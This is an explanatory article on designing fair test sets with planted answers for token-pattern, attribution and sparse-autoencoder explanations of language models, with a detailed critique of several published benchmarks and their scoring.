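# Building fair test sets for token-based explanations of language model behaviour

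## What token-based explanations are and why their tests use planted answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A token-based explanation describes the model's behaviour in terms of these tokens. It may identify the tokens in a prompt that mattered for an answer, the tokens that distinguish one batch of outputs from another, or the tokens that a component inside the model responds to. People who build or audit language models use such explanations to look for hidden patterns in a model's behaviour, such as writing about men whenever the job in the prompt is a doctor's. Nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's behaviour to check an explanation against them, so researchers build test data in which they have planted the answer themselves.

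Chance strongly affects what a language model writes. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. After "The doctor said that", for example, the token "he" might have probability 0.6 and "she" 0.3. Each drawn token changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two runs of the same prompt soon produce different text. A difference between two stories, one from each of two prompts, is therefore very weak evidence about the prompts. A comparison needs many texts from each prompt and a way to distinguish systematic differences from chance.

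People are not good at comparing groups of texts by eye. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, recruited 50 crowd workers to compare groups of ten short texts. In one task the texts described a harvest, and the only systematic difference between the groups was the crops. Only a quarter of the participants who worked unaided found it, and 54% of participants reported differences that were not there.

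### Three forms of explanation

A token pattern is a set of tokens that occur together more often in one set of generated texts than in another. Hedderich and colleagues say that a pattern $p$ occurs in a text $g$ if $p \subseteq set(g)$, meaning that every token of $p$ appears in $g$, in any order and at any distance. Suppose {he, him} occurs in 80 of 100 doctor stories from one prompt and in 45 of 100 from another. This suggests that the doctors' gender differs between the two sets, but a reader would have to check the stories, since {he, him} can also occur in a story about a woman doctor and her male patient. When the same researchers asked a Llama model for a short story about a doctor's day, 73% of the doctors were women. When they added the surname Smith to the prompt, 99% were men.

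Token scores, also called attribution or salience scores, concern a single output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines them as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with one number for each of the $n$ input tokens, where $a_i$ estimates how much token $i$ mattered to the prediction. Suppose a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative labels "The plot drags but the acting is great" as positive. A method might give "great" a score of 0.7, "drags" −0.4 and "the" 0.0. Some methods delete or mask a token and record the change in the output, some compute how steeply the output would respond to a tiny change in the token's internal representation, and others fit a simple model to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to that review. These quantities are all well defined, but *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*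 (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that calling any of them "importance" needs an argument.

A feature description is a short explanation of what makes one of a model's internal features active. These features mostly come from sparse autoencoders. At a given point inside a language model, each token has a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to turn this list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and to rebuild the original list from it as closely as possible. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, which is active on a token when the entry is not zero.

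A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to describe by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore gave a second language model texts on which a feature was active and had it write the description. One feature was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its description begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), treats such a description as a hypothesis. It predicts the feature's activity on tokens that the describing model was not given, and the prediction can be wrong.

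### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for strictly separating the two because many papers conflated them. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst case, and gave the example of a judge who mistakes such an explanation for the model's real reason for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

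In the film review, a method might give its top score to "the" instead of "great". Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, describe the resulting dilemma, in which either the method has failed or the model really does rely on "the". We can't tell which from the review. A human reader would mark the explanation down in both cases, and would be wrong to do so in the second.

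This is why human labels cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that detects cancer in X-ray images from two hospitals. One is a cancer centre, which sees more cancer and prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, so the model may learn to rely on the timestamp. A radiologist asked to mark the relevant part of the image will still mark the tumour. An explanation that correctly highlights the timestamp then gets no credit, while one that wrongly highlights the tumour gets full marks. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human labels also reflect what people think the model should do, whereas an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

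Measuring whether explanations help people at their work does not avoid the problem either, because an explanation can be helpful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight was random. Such user studies still measure something useful, but they presuppose faithfulness, as Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) note in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, their review of constructed tests for image explanations.

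Sun compared three kinds of highlighted explanation and found a tension between faithfulness and agreement with human annotators, which was strongest for explanations made of pairs of phrases. The finding is only suggestive, because the comparison measured faithfulness by deleting parts of the input, and that test is disputed.

"True of the model" means something different for each form of explanation. A faithful token pattern describes a difference that would still be there if the model wrote another thousand texts from each prompt. Faithful token scores identify the tokens that this output depended on. A feature description is true if the feature is active where the description predicts. This is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can record the activations, but it establishes less. As Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, a feature may track the sentiment of a review well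 without affecting the model's own decision about sentiment.

### The steps of a test with planted answers

In ordinary data, nobody knows in advance which hidden habits an explanation should uncover. A planted difference is a change that a test designer makes to the data so that the right explanation is known in advance. The online catalogue of explanation metrics from the German research centre DFKI distinguishes tests by the source of their answers. An answer that follows from how the data were made can test whether an explanation is true of the model, while an answer from human annotators tests plausibility. Constructed data do not always meet the catalogue's further condition that, ideally, the data should allow only one valid reason for each output.

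The work runs in the following order. The example is a small test of methods that find token patterns.

1. **Choose the base texts.** The designer generates 200 film reviews from one prompt and splits them at random into two halves. Any difference between the halves is so far an accident.
2. **Plant a difference.** The designer inserts "frankly" into 30 of the 100 reviews in the second half. Hedderich and colleagues used replacements of words and phrases in the benchmarks for their own method, Spotlight. Other designers plant a topic, a style or a change in a latent, which is a hidden variable behind a text, such as its tone, or an internal direction of the model that an experimenter can turn up or down.
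3. **Write the answer key,** the list of explanations that the test counts as correct. {frankly} belongs on it. Whether {frankly, the} also earns credit is a decision to take now, before any method has produced results that might influence it.
4. **Check the manipulation.** A manipulation check is a measurement showing that the planted change reached the text, or that the model uses it. Here a count is enough: the model may have written "frankly" of its own accord in a few reviews of the first half, which makes the real difference smaller than 30 in 100. Token scores need more. A designer can plant a cue word in the training reviews of one class, but the trained model may still go by "great" and "dull", and then an answer key that lists the cue is wrong.
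5. **Run the methods,** all of them on the same texts.
6. **Score the results** against the key.
7. **Run controls.** One control is a null set, test data with no systematic difference or usable cue, such as the two halves before anyone inserted "frankly". A sound method should report nothing there. Another is to look for an explanation-free rule, a rule that scores well from how the test items were built, without reading the explanation. If every text that activates a feature is prose and every other text is computer code, the rule "answer yes to prose" gets everything right whatever the description says.

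The fourth step is the easiest to skip, and mistakes in it probably do the most harm. When the planting has failed, a faithful method loses marks for not reporting something that isn't there, and its score looks the same as a bad method's.

### Scoring measures

Five measures cover most of the scoring. The first three compare a list of reported items with the answer key. Balanced accuracy is used for yes/no predictions and correlation for numerical ones.

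| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the reported items that are in the key | A method reports 8 patterns and 6 are in the key: 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of the key that the method reports | The key holds 10 patterns and the method reports 6 of them: 6/10 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share correct on true "yes" items and the share correct on true "no" items | 8 of 10 active texts and 81 of 90 inactive texts correct: (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 |
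| Correlation (Pearson's) | How closely two series of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | Real activations 0, 0, 4, 0 and predicted ones 0, 2, 2, 0: 0.58 |

A method can get perfect recall by selecting every token, as Zhou and colleagues observe. If the key holds 10 tokens and a method reports 1,000, including those 10, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.01. The plain average of the two would be about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02 because it stays close to the lower figure. Precision and recall also require a list of selected tokens, so when a method gives each token a score, researchers usually take the $k$ highest-scoring ones. A small $k$ can leave out planted tokens, while a large $k$ lets in many irrelevant ones.

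All three measures depend on what counts as a match. If the key holds {Dear, Professor} and a method reports {Professor}, strict scoring counts two errors, a false report and a miss. A designer who gives credit for partial matches will get a different number from the same output.

Balanced accuracy is meant for lopsided data, which feature descriptions involve. Paulo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of the relevant texts activate a given feature. In a natural sample of text, someone who knew nothing about the feature could answer "inactive" every time and be right more than 99.99% of the time. Their balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

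Researchers use correlation to score simulation, in which a second language model reads a description and predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. In the table's example, the prediction puts half of the activity on the right token and half on its neighbour. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 1, 0 would score a perfect 1 even though the real peak is four times as high.

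### Construction bias

Planting the answer removes one source of error but can introduce construction bias, an advantage that one kind of explanation gets from how the test set was built. Suppose the designer plants a difference by swapping words, so the answer key is a list of words. A method that outputs a list of words can match that key exactly. A method that outputs "the second group sounds more candid" may describe the change better, but someone must translate its sentence before it can be scored against the key. If the designer plants a change of tone instead, the advantage may reverse, because tone leaves small traces in hundreds of tokens and no short list of them is the right one. Neither test contains a mistake, but a reader who sees only the final scores can't tell whether a method did well because it is better or because it suits the kind of difference planted. Sun makes a related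 point about tests of step-by-step reasoning, where the "ground truth" stays tied to the particular tasks and constructions that produced it. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, a 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, poses the experimental question of how far the results of such a test depend on the kind of known-answer test set used. Answering it requires varying the construction while keeping the methods fixed, most fully in a crossed design, where every method is tested on every kind of planted difference.

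## Planting token differences in generated texts

The easiest difference to plant is a change of words, because a short program can make the change and determines the answer key. Hedderich and colleagues built three benchmarks this way for Spotlight, their procedure for comparing two prompts or two models through token patterns. The benchmarks are simple, and anyone who plants words will run into most of the problems they have.

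### Splitting one set of texts in two

For each benchmark, a language model wrote a large set of texts $G_o$ from the same prompt. The researchers divided the set into two halves, $G_o^1$ and $G_o^2$, and put each half through its own replacement rules:

$$G_1 = t_1(G_o^1), \qquad G_2 = t_2(G_o^2)$$

Either set of rules may leave its texts unchanged. The texts still differ by chance, but the only systematic difference comes from the rules.

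A designer could instead write two prompts, one for stories about male doctors and one for stories about female doctors. But the model might also make the men surgeons and the women paediatricians, so the designer would not know every difference that belonged on the answer key.

Let $n_1(p)$ be the number of texts in $G_1$ that contain every token of a pattern $p$, and let $n_2(p)$ be the number in $G_2$. The task is to find the patterns for which the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. Repetition within a text is ignored, so a story with one "he" counts the same as a story with thirty.

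### The methods

The comparison covered eight methods. The simplest, c-tf-idf, ranks single tokens by how typical their frequency is of one group. SPuManTE looks for sets of tokens with a statistically significant link to one group. PySubgroup and Cortana search for combinations of conditions, such as "contains *he*" and "contains *him*", under which one group is over-represented. Premise, explained below, selects patterns by data compression. The other three were language models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and GPT-4o. They received all the texts in one prompt, with a request for a short answer naming words or phrases that differed systematically.

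Some of these methods were given information that nobody comparing two real prompts would have. The researchers cut c-tf-idf's list at the true number of patterns, and they told PySubgroup and Cortana the length of the longest true pattern. Premise ran with its default settings, so this part of the setup favoured the other three methods, even though two of Spotlight's developers, Hedderich and Fischer, had also developed Premise.

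### Benchmark 1: pronouns in stories about doctors

Llama 2 wrote 750 short stories about a day in the life of a Dr. Li, and the doctor was a man in 426 of them. The researchers discarded the other 324, in case the stories about women differed in other ways. They then changed "he" to "she", and "him" and "his" to "her", in some of the remaining stories. Half of the stories in $G_1$ kept a male doctor, compared with 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% in $G_2$. The answer key lists nine single tokens, which are the pronouns that the rules removed or inserted, with capitalised forms listed separately. A method passes if it reports any gendered pronoun.

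The rules are crude. The first gendered pronoun in a story decides the doctor's gender, so a story about a female doctor that opens with her male patient can be counted as one about a man. The replacement also changes the patient's pronouns, but not words like "sir" and "husband". These flaws don't make the answer key wrong, because it lists only pronouns. They do make "he" a more reliable signal than "she", because "he" never appears in an altered story, while "she" can appear in an unaltered one if Dr. Li has a female nurse.

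The results with 80% male doctors in $G_2$ were as follows. A dash means the method could not process that many texts, and "openings" means the researchers gave the model only the first two sentences of each story.

| Method | 10 texts per group | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-tf-idf | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| PySubgroup | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Premise | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
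| Cortana | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| SPuManTE | fail | fail | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | pass | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, openings | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Llama 70B | pass | fail | – | – | – |
| Llama 70B, openings | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Llama 8B | fail | fail | fail | – | – |
| Llama 8B, openings | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The researchers also varied the share of male doctors while keeping 100 texts per group. c-tf-idf and PySubgroup passed at every level, as did GPT-4o and the larger Llama on openings. Premise missed the difference at 60% but found it at 70% and above. Cortana and the smaller Llama failed at every level.

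The rows for openings are not quite comparable with the others. A story that begins "Dr. Li woke at six. The hospital was already busy." has no pronoun in its first two sentences, so shortening the texts to their openings weakens the planted difference by an unknown amount. The manipulation check has to use the texts the method will receive.

### How the rate and the group size set the difficulty

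Whether a method can find the difference depends partly on how much evidence the texts contain. A two-proportion test gives a rough measure. If a share $p_1$ of the texts in one group and $p_2$ in the other have some property, each group has $n$ texts, and $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares, then

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

By convention, researchers treat a $z$ above about 2 or below about −2 as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone produces one that large only about 5% of the time. If one group has 50% male doctors and the other has 80%, $z$ is about 1.4 with 10 texts per group, 3.1 with 50 and 6.3 with 200. If the shares are 50% and 60%, $z$ is only 2.0 even with 200. Because $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, a designer who halves the difference needs about four times as many texts to reach the same $z$.

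Premise relies on the idea that a good set of patterns lets one describe the data in fewer bits, rather than on this test. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* to find words that go with a classifier's mistakes. Suppose "he" occurs in 50 of 100 stories in $G_1$ and 80 of 100 in $G_2$. Stating which of the 200 stories contain it takes $\log_2 \binom{200}{130}$ bits, about 183. Doing so for each group separately takes $\log_2 \binom{100}{50} + \log_2 \binom{100}{80}$, about 165. Describing the pattern also takes bits, and Premise adds it only if the total falls. Tokens that usually occur together save more bits because one pattern can cover them all.

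Besides using compression, the 2021 version of Premise discards any candidate that fails Fisher's exact test at $p < 0.01$. This test directly computes how often chance would produce a split between the groups at least as lopsided as the observed one. If the Spotlight runs kept that threshold, it would explain every pass and fail by Premise in benchmark 1. The table is based on "he" occurring in exactly the planted share of stories.

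| Male doctors in $G_1$ and $G_2$ | Texts per group | $z$ | Fisher's $p$, one-sided | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 80% | 10 | 1.4 | 0.17 | missed it |
| 50%, 80% | 50 | 3.1 | 0.002 | found it |
| 50%, 70% | 100 | 2.9 | 0.003 | found it |
| 50%, 60% | 100 | 1.4 | 0.10 | missed it |
| 50%, 60% | 200 | 2.0 | 0.03 | no result reported |

To get a p-value below 0.01 when comparing 50% with 60%, the designer would need roughly 290 stories in each group, but splitting the 426 stories in half gives only 213. Premise's failure at 60% is therefore probably weak evidence of how well it searches, because there were too few stories for such a cautious method.

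c-tf-idf passed with 10 texts per group, even though $z$ is only 1.4 at that size, which is not good statistical evidence of a difference. It ranks tokens by frequency and always fills its list, even when the differences could be due to chance. It also counts every occurrence of a token. Ten stories with fifteen pronouns each give it 150 occurrences but only ten independent observations, because the rules change all of a story's pronouns together.

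### What a pass in benchmark 1 is worth

The criterion, as Hedderich and colleagues state it, does not penalize extra patterns. A method that reports {he} and forty chance patterns passes, just like one that reports {he} alone. Because c-tf-idf lists nine tokens, it has nine chances to include a pronoun, while the language models were instructed to be brief. A method also does not have to identify the group in which the pronoun is more frequent.

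A program that printed "he" without reading any texts would also get a perfect score in every condition, because the right answer never changes. The designer could prevent this by planting pronouns in some pairs of groups and something unrelated in others, so that no single answer is right for every pair.

Reporting precision would also help. The two halves come from the same prompt, so a reported pattern unrelated to pronouns is almost certainly a false alarm, and the designer can count these. Under the present criterion, benchmark 1 can show that a method misses an obvious difference, as Cortana did with 200 stories per group, but not which of the passing methods is better. It also penalises Premise for reporting nothing when the evidence is weak, which is how an auditor would usually want a method to behave.

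### Benchmark 2: formal and informal emails

The second benchmark tests longer patterns. Llama 2 wrote 500 emails from a student to a professor for each of ten prompts, such as a request for an extension or for a letter of recommendation. For each prompt, 250 emails stayed formal, and a program used rules to replace formal phrases with informal ones in the other 250. "Dear Professor" might become "Hi", "Sup" or "Howdy", "would like to" became "wanna", and "I hope this email finds you well." might become "Long time no see, hope all's good!" Another rule added emojis. The program applied each matching rule with probability 0.3 and picked a replacement at random when a rule had several. The answer key contains both sides of every rule, which makes 32 to 35 patterns per prompt, each one to ten tokens long.

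Some of these patterns are much easier to detect than others. If every email opens with "Dear Professor", the phrase will appear in all 250 formal emails and about 175 of the others, and each of the five informal salutations will appear in about 15 emails. But if only 12 of the 250 emails to be altered contain "are not", its replacement "ain't" will appear in about four of them. Four texts against none is weak evidence, since chance alone would put all four in the altered group one time in sixteen. To pass Fisher's test at 0.01, a token that never occurs in one group has to occur in at least seven texts of the other. Yet "ain't" and "Dear Professor" have the same weight in the answer key. A designer can count the planted tokens after the replacement and remove from the key those that appear in too few texts.

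Premise achieved an F1 of 0.37, while c-tf-idf, PySubgroup and Cortana scored zero on precision, recall and F1. The experiment did not include SPuManTE or the language models. Some of the failures follow from how the methods work. C-tf-idf can only report single tokens, and the researchers limited PySubgroup to patterns of four tokens because five would have taken more than ten hours per prompt.

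But these methods may have found real differences despite scoring zero. Seven of the nine informal greetings and sign-offs that the rules can insert contain an exclamation mark. An email with one formal greeting and one formal sign-off that the rules can replace has about a 41% chance of gaining at least one exclamation mark. If the formal emails rarely use exclamation marks, {!} is among the strongest differences between the groups. The answer key lists only the phrases that the rules inserted or removed, so it omits side effects such as {!}. Three of the first four patterns that PySubgroup reported for the first prompt include an exclamation mark, and all three count as errors.

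An answer key that copies the replacement rules misses some of the differences they create. Every rule changes the counts of the smaller units inside its phrases, and often of units that several phrases share. A fairer key would also include any single token whose count the rules changed substantially. The designer can find these tokens by comparing the counts in each half before and after the replacement.

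### Strict and soft matching

The 0.37 comes from strict matching, in which a reported pattern must exactly match an entry in the key. The researchers also computed a soft score, which accepts any reported pattern that shares at least one word with an entry. With soft scoring, Premise had a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7, which give an F1 of about 0.79, roughly double the strict score for the same output.

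In 2021, Hedderich and colleagues had used a third rule for Premise, with graded credit. It gives each reported pattern $p_d$ the largest share that it covers of any planted pattern $p_g$:

$$\max_{p_g} \frac{|p_d \cap p_g|}{|p_g|}$$

The first four patterns that Premise reported for the first email prompt show how much depends on this choice.

| Reported pattern | Closest entry in the key | Strict | Soft | Graded |
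|---|---|---|---|---|
| {Dear, Professor} | {Dear, Professor} | correct | correct | 1 |
| {finds, well, hope, email} | the eight tokens of "I hope this email finds you well." | wrong | correct | 0.5 |
| {plz, wanna} | {plz} and {wanna}, from separate rules | wrong | correct | 1 |
| {forward, hearing, from, look} | none | wrong | wrong | 0 |

Strict matching is too harsh on the second pattern. Any reader would recognise the greeting, and the missing tokens are mostly common ones such as "I" and "you", which add little because they occur in nearly every email. The third pattern joins two abbreviations that the program inserted independently. A reader loses almost no information about what changed, but strict scoring counts the pattern as a false report, and also counts two misses unless Premise listed the abbreviations separately as well.

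The fourth pattern is more worrying because no rule changes "I look forward to hearing from you", so there is no planted difference for a correct method to report. Most likely the phrase happened to be more common in one half. At a threshold of 0.01, up to one in a hundred candidates with no real difference will pass Fisher's test, and Premise examines many candidates. The 2021 paper states that it does not correct for this and relies on compression to remove the false positives. But a stock phrase whose words nearly always occur together compresses well even when both groups use it equally often. Running Premise on the two halves before the replacement would show whether it already reports the phrase.

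Soft matching is too lenient. As Hedderich and colleagues word the rule, {you} counts as correct because it overlaps with "I hope this email finds you well." and five of the informal phrases. The first four tokens on c-tf-idf's list were "to", "you", "and" and "your", and the first three would get credit. So would Cortana's {like, personalized}, because of the "like" in "would like to". A reader could not learn from these patterns that the second group of emails is informal. The other methods still did worse than Premise on the soft score over their full lists, so the ranking doesn't depend on these accidental matches, but the soft precision of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten patterns are useful.

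Graded credit is the best of the three, but it divides only by the length of the planted pattern, so a method could get full credit by reporting one pattern that contains every token in the texts. Dividing instead by the number of tokens in either pattern (the Jaccard index) makes extra tokens lower the score. {plz, wanna} would then get 0.5, the same as the incomplete greeting.

Premise has also scored far higher than 0.37 on another test, so 0.37 is not a general measure of its accuracy. In a 2021 experiment, Hedderich and colleagues inserted twelve patterns into about 3,400 English sentences from a standard corpus, each pattern into roughly 150 of them. They drew the words of each pattern at random from the vocabulary and made sure that those words never occurred together in the original sentences. Premise's F1 was above 0.92. Such patterns are easy for Premise to find because it looks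 for tokens that occur together. The words of a real greeting are harder to pick out because they also occur throughout the rest of the email. The two tests also differ in other ways, including how many texts contain each pattern, but it seems likely that much of the difference in scores comes from the choice of words to plant.

### Benchmark 3: adjectives in film reviews

The third benchmark varies how often each difference occurs. Llama 3.1 wrote 10,000 short positive reviews of randomly chosen films. Half stayed unchanged. In the other half, a program picked out adjectives and adverbs with a positive score in SentiWordNet, a dictionary of word sentiment, and replaced every occurrence with an antonym supplied by the same Llama model. The answer key contains the original words and their antonyms, 1,106 single tokens in total. A few of these are very common and most are rare, as is usual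 for words.

Hedderich and colleagues report recall separately for different ranges of word frequency. All the methods they ran except Cortana found the most frequent words, and recall fell for rarer words. Only PySubgroup reliably found words of medium frequency.

PySubgroup succeeded with information that Premise didn't have. The researchers had given it the length of the longest true pattern, one token, so it couldn't go wrong by combining tokens. They had remarked in the 2021 paper that this kind of help gives a method an advantage it wouldn't have in the real world. The published result is also recall, so false reports again don't lower the score.

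Low recall on the rarest words is partly unavoidable. A word that occurs in six reviews on one side and none on the other doesn't reach significance under Fisher's test at 0.01, however good the search. Splitting the results by frequency shows this limit, which a single F1 over all 1,106 words would hide. This split is the best idea in the three benchmarks and would have helped in the second one too.

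Rule-based replacement also does the most damage to the texts in this benchmark. Once "kind" is in the dictionary of antonyms, "one of a kind" becomes "one of a cruel". The rules change adjectives and adverbs but not verbs, so a reviewer may still have "loved" a film now described as dreadful. This doesn't affect methods that only count tokens, but a language model reading the reviews might reasonably report that the second group is incoherent, which is true but not in the answer key. The benchmark defines sentiment as a list of words, and the researchers acknowledge that some kinds of difference may not be expressible as replacements.

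### Do long texts still rule out language models?

Hedderich and colleagues tested the language models only on the first benchmark. They excluded them from the other two because the models couldn't process so much text, and shortening the texts would have cut off differences planted further down. Some of the obstacles were hardware and account limits rather than limits on how much the models could read. The larger Llama ran out of memory, and GPT-4o failed at 50 stories per group because of a limit on tokens per minute, although those 100 stories total only about 44,000 tokens.

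Based on average text length, a comparison takes about 128,500 tokens per prompt in benchmark 2 and about 1.93 million in benchmark 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for the company's 2026 model. Models count tokens slightly differently, but benchmark 2 now fits easily, so the original reason for leaving language models out of it no longer holds. Benchmark 3 is still too long. A designer could include about 2,400 reviews per group instead of 5,000, but this would lose more of the rare words.

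However, a model can read all the texts and still fail to compare them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions such as which label is most common among a long series of short texts. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, about the size of one comparison in benchmark 2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62 out of 100, GPT-5 scored 46, and GPT-5.2 scored 23, largely because GPT-5.2 often declined to attempt the task. Adding the correct label next to each text raised scores by only 1 to 11 points. So the models' main difficulty was adding up many small judgements, which is also necessary for finding systematic differences between two groups. Similarly, in benchmark 1, GPT-4o passed with 100 openings per group but failed with 150, even though more texts make the evidence stronger. These models are all older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores can't establish how it would do.

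*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a way around the length limit. The input is stored as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to inspect it, split it up and call itself on the pieces, so it can work with all 10,000 reviews. But the model can also write code to count every token in both groups and rank the differences, which is roughly what c-tf-idf does. Its score would then depend on the program it wrote, so a designer who wants to compare language models with data mining should keep that program along with the answer.

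## Planting differences of topic, style or an internal latent

A program that swaps words changes only the words on its list. Outputs from two real prompts more often differ in topic or style. For example, more of the stories may take place in a hospital, or the answers may be friendlier. To plant such a difference, a designer can pick texts that have the property, ask a model to write them, or change the model's internal state while it writes. These texts read more naturally than texts with swapped words, which can contain phrases like "one of a cruel". But there is no list of replacements to use as the answer key, so the designer has to decide which explanations are correct and find out what else changed.

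### Generating texts from known combinations

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built SynD5, 300 test problems for methods that describe in a sentence how two groups of texts differ. They chose 14 topics, 9 genres and 7 languages, then had GPT-4 and Claude write 54,000 texts, each for a random combination of the three, such as a French rap about a sports team recruiting athletes. Topic is therefore unrelated to genre and language in the pool as a whole, which is rarely true of texts from the web.

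Each problem compares two groups of ten texts that differ in two ways. The target is the difference that the stated goal is to find, such as topic. The distractor is a second planted difference that a correct explanation should not include. If language is the distractor, one group is entirely in English and the other entirely in French. The target is often weaker, because the share of texts that have their group's topic is 60%, 80% or 100%.

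Zhong and colleagues do not specify what the remaining texts are about, which matters with groups this small. If they are about the other group's topic, the 60% setting gives six sports texts in one group and four in the other, and chance produces a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. If they are about something else, the split is six to none, which chance produces about once in 200 times.

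The paper's system works in two stages. A language model reads sample texts and the goal, and proposes descriptions such as "is sports-related". A smaller model then judges whether each description is true of each text, and the system outputs the description whose rate of being true differs most between the groups. With GPT-4 making the proposals, the system solved 27% of the problems when given the goal and 15% without it.

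### When a distractor is fair

A method that isn't given the goal can't do well on SynD5, even if it detects differences perfectly. If it reports the largest difference, it will name the distractor whenever the target share is below 100%. At 100%, the two differences are equally large, so it has an even chance of naming the target. The three shares are equally likely, so such a method would solve about one problem in six.

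Token-pattern methods are in this position because their only input is two groups of texts. Zhong and colleagues examined the top five words from Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that learns which words separate the groups. When the target difference was topic and the distractor was language (English against German), the top words included "the" and "die" instead of topic words. They call this a catastrophic failure. But "the" and "die" correctly describe how the two groups differ, and are wrong only because the goal was to find the difference in topic.

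Whether to penalise it depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to compare the side effects of two drugs doesn't need to hear that one group of patients wrote in French. An auditor looking for hidden habits in a model does need to hear it, and usually can't name the relevant dimension in advance. For an audit, then, I would not count a distractor as an error at all. (It is, after all, a difference that somebody planted.)

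A designer can keep the distractor and still treat all the methods alike. One option is to label both differences separately in the answer key and report how often each method finds the target, the distractor or neither. Another is to pass every method's output through the same filter, which deletes items unrelated to the goal. The designer can also remove the distractor by giving both groups the same mix of languages, so that language still varies within the groups but no longer distinguishes them.

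SynD5's construction also biases it, but in the opposite direction from the word-swap benchmarks, because its answer key consists of sentences. The system that Zhong and colleagues tested on it even selects its sample texts so that no single word is much more common on one side, to stop the language model from proposing single-word differences.

### Selecting texts and rewriting them

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested feature descriptions as a way to compare groups of texts. They ran each text through a Llama model with a sparse autoencoder and recorded which of the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features were active. The explanation lists the descriptions of the features whose frequency differs most between the groups. Before applying the method to real models, they tried it on two planted differences.

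The film genre test compared descriptions of films in one genre with 500 descriptions of other films. For the tone test, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in each of 13 tones, and each rewritten set was compared with the originals. GPT-5 then graded how similar the top five feature descriptions were to the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average grade was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

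Individual grades make these averages easier to interpret. For action films, "Action movie plot developments and dramatic confrontations" got full credit. "Will they/won't they writing tropes" got half credit for romance, as did "Q/A transition points in educational content" for an organised tone. Most readers would recognise romance from its description, but I doubt many would infer an organised tone from the other. An average of 0.75 could mean full credit for half of the genres and half credit for the rest, so it doesn't measure how often a user would learn the right answer.

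As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues showed both groups to GPT-5 and asked for one sentence on the main difference. It scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. GPT-5 was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own wording. But the grading prompt gives credit for the closest match when an answer lists several items, so a list of five features probably had more chances to match than one sentence. Given these possible biases, the 0.02 gap on tones is too small to show which method is better.

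In both constructions, the groups also differ in ways the labels do not capture. The genre labels come from real films, and action films differ from other films in their characters and settings too. In the tone test, GPT-4o wrote the rewritten responses but not the originals, so its own habits also separate the groups. This flaw is easier to repair, because the designer could ask GPT-4o to rewrite the originals as well while keeping their tone.

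In another test, Jiang and colleagues planted a correlation within a single set of texts. They mixed ten generated texts into 990 from the Pile, a large public text collection. In one version the ten were Croatian texts full of emojis, in another they explained the rules of baseball in slang, and in a third they gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The method searched for pairs of features with a high normalised pointwise mutual information:

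$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both features. The value is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only occur together. If 10 texts in 1,000 are Croatian and 30 contain emojis, including all the Croatian ones, the NPMI is 0.76. The method then discards pairs with similar descriptions, because associations like "dog" with "pet" are obvious.

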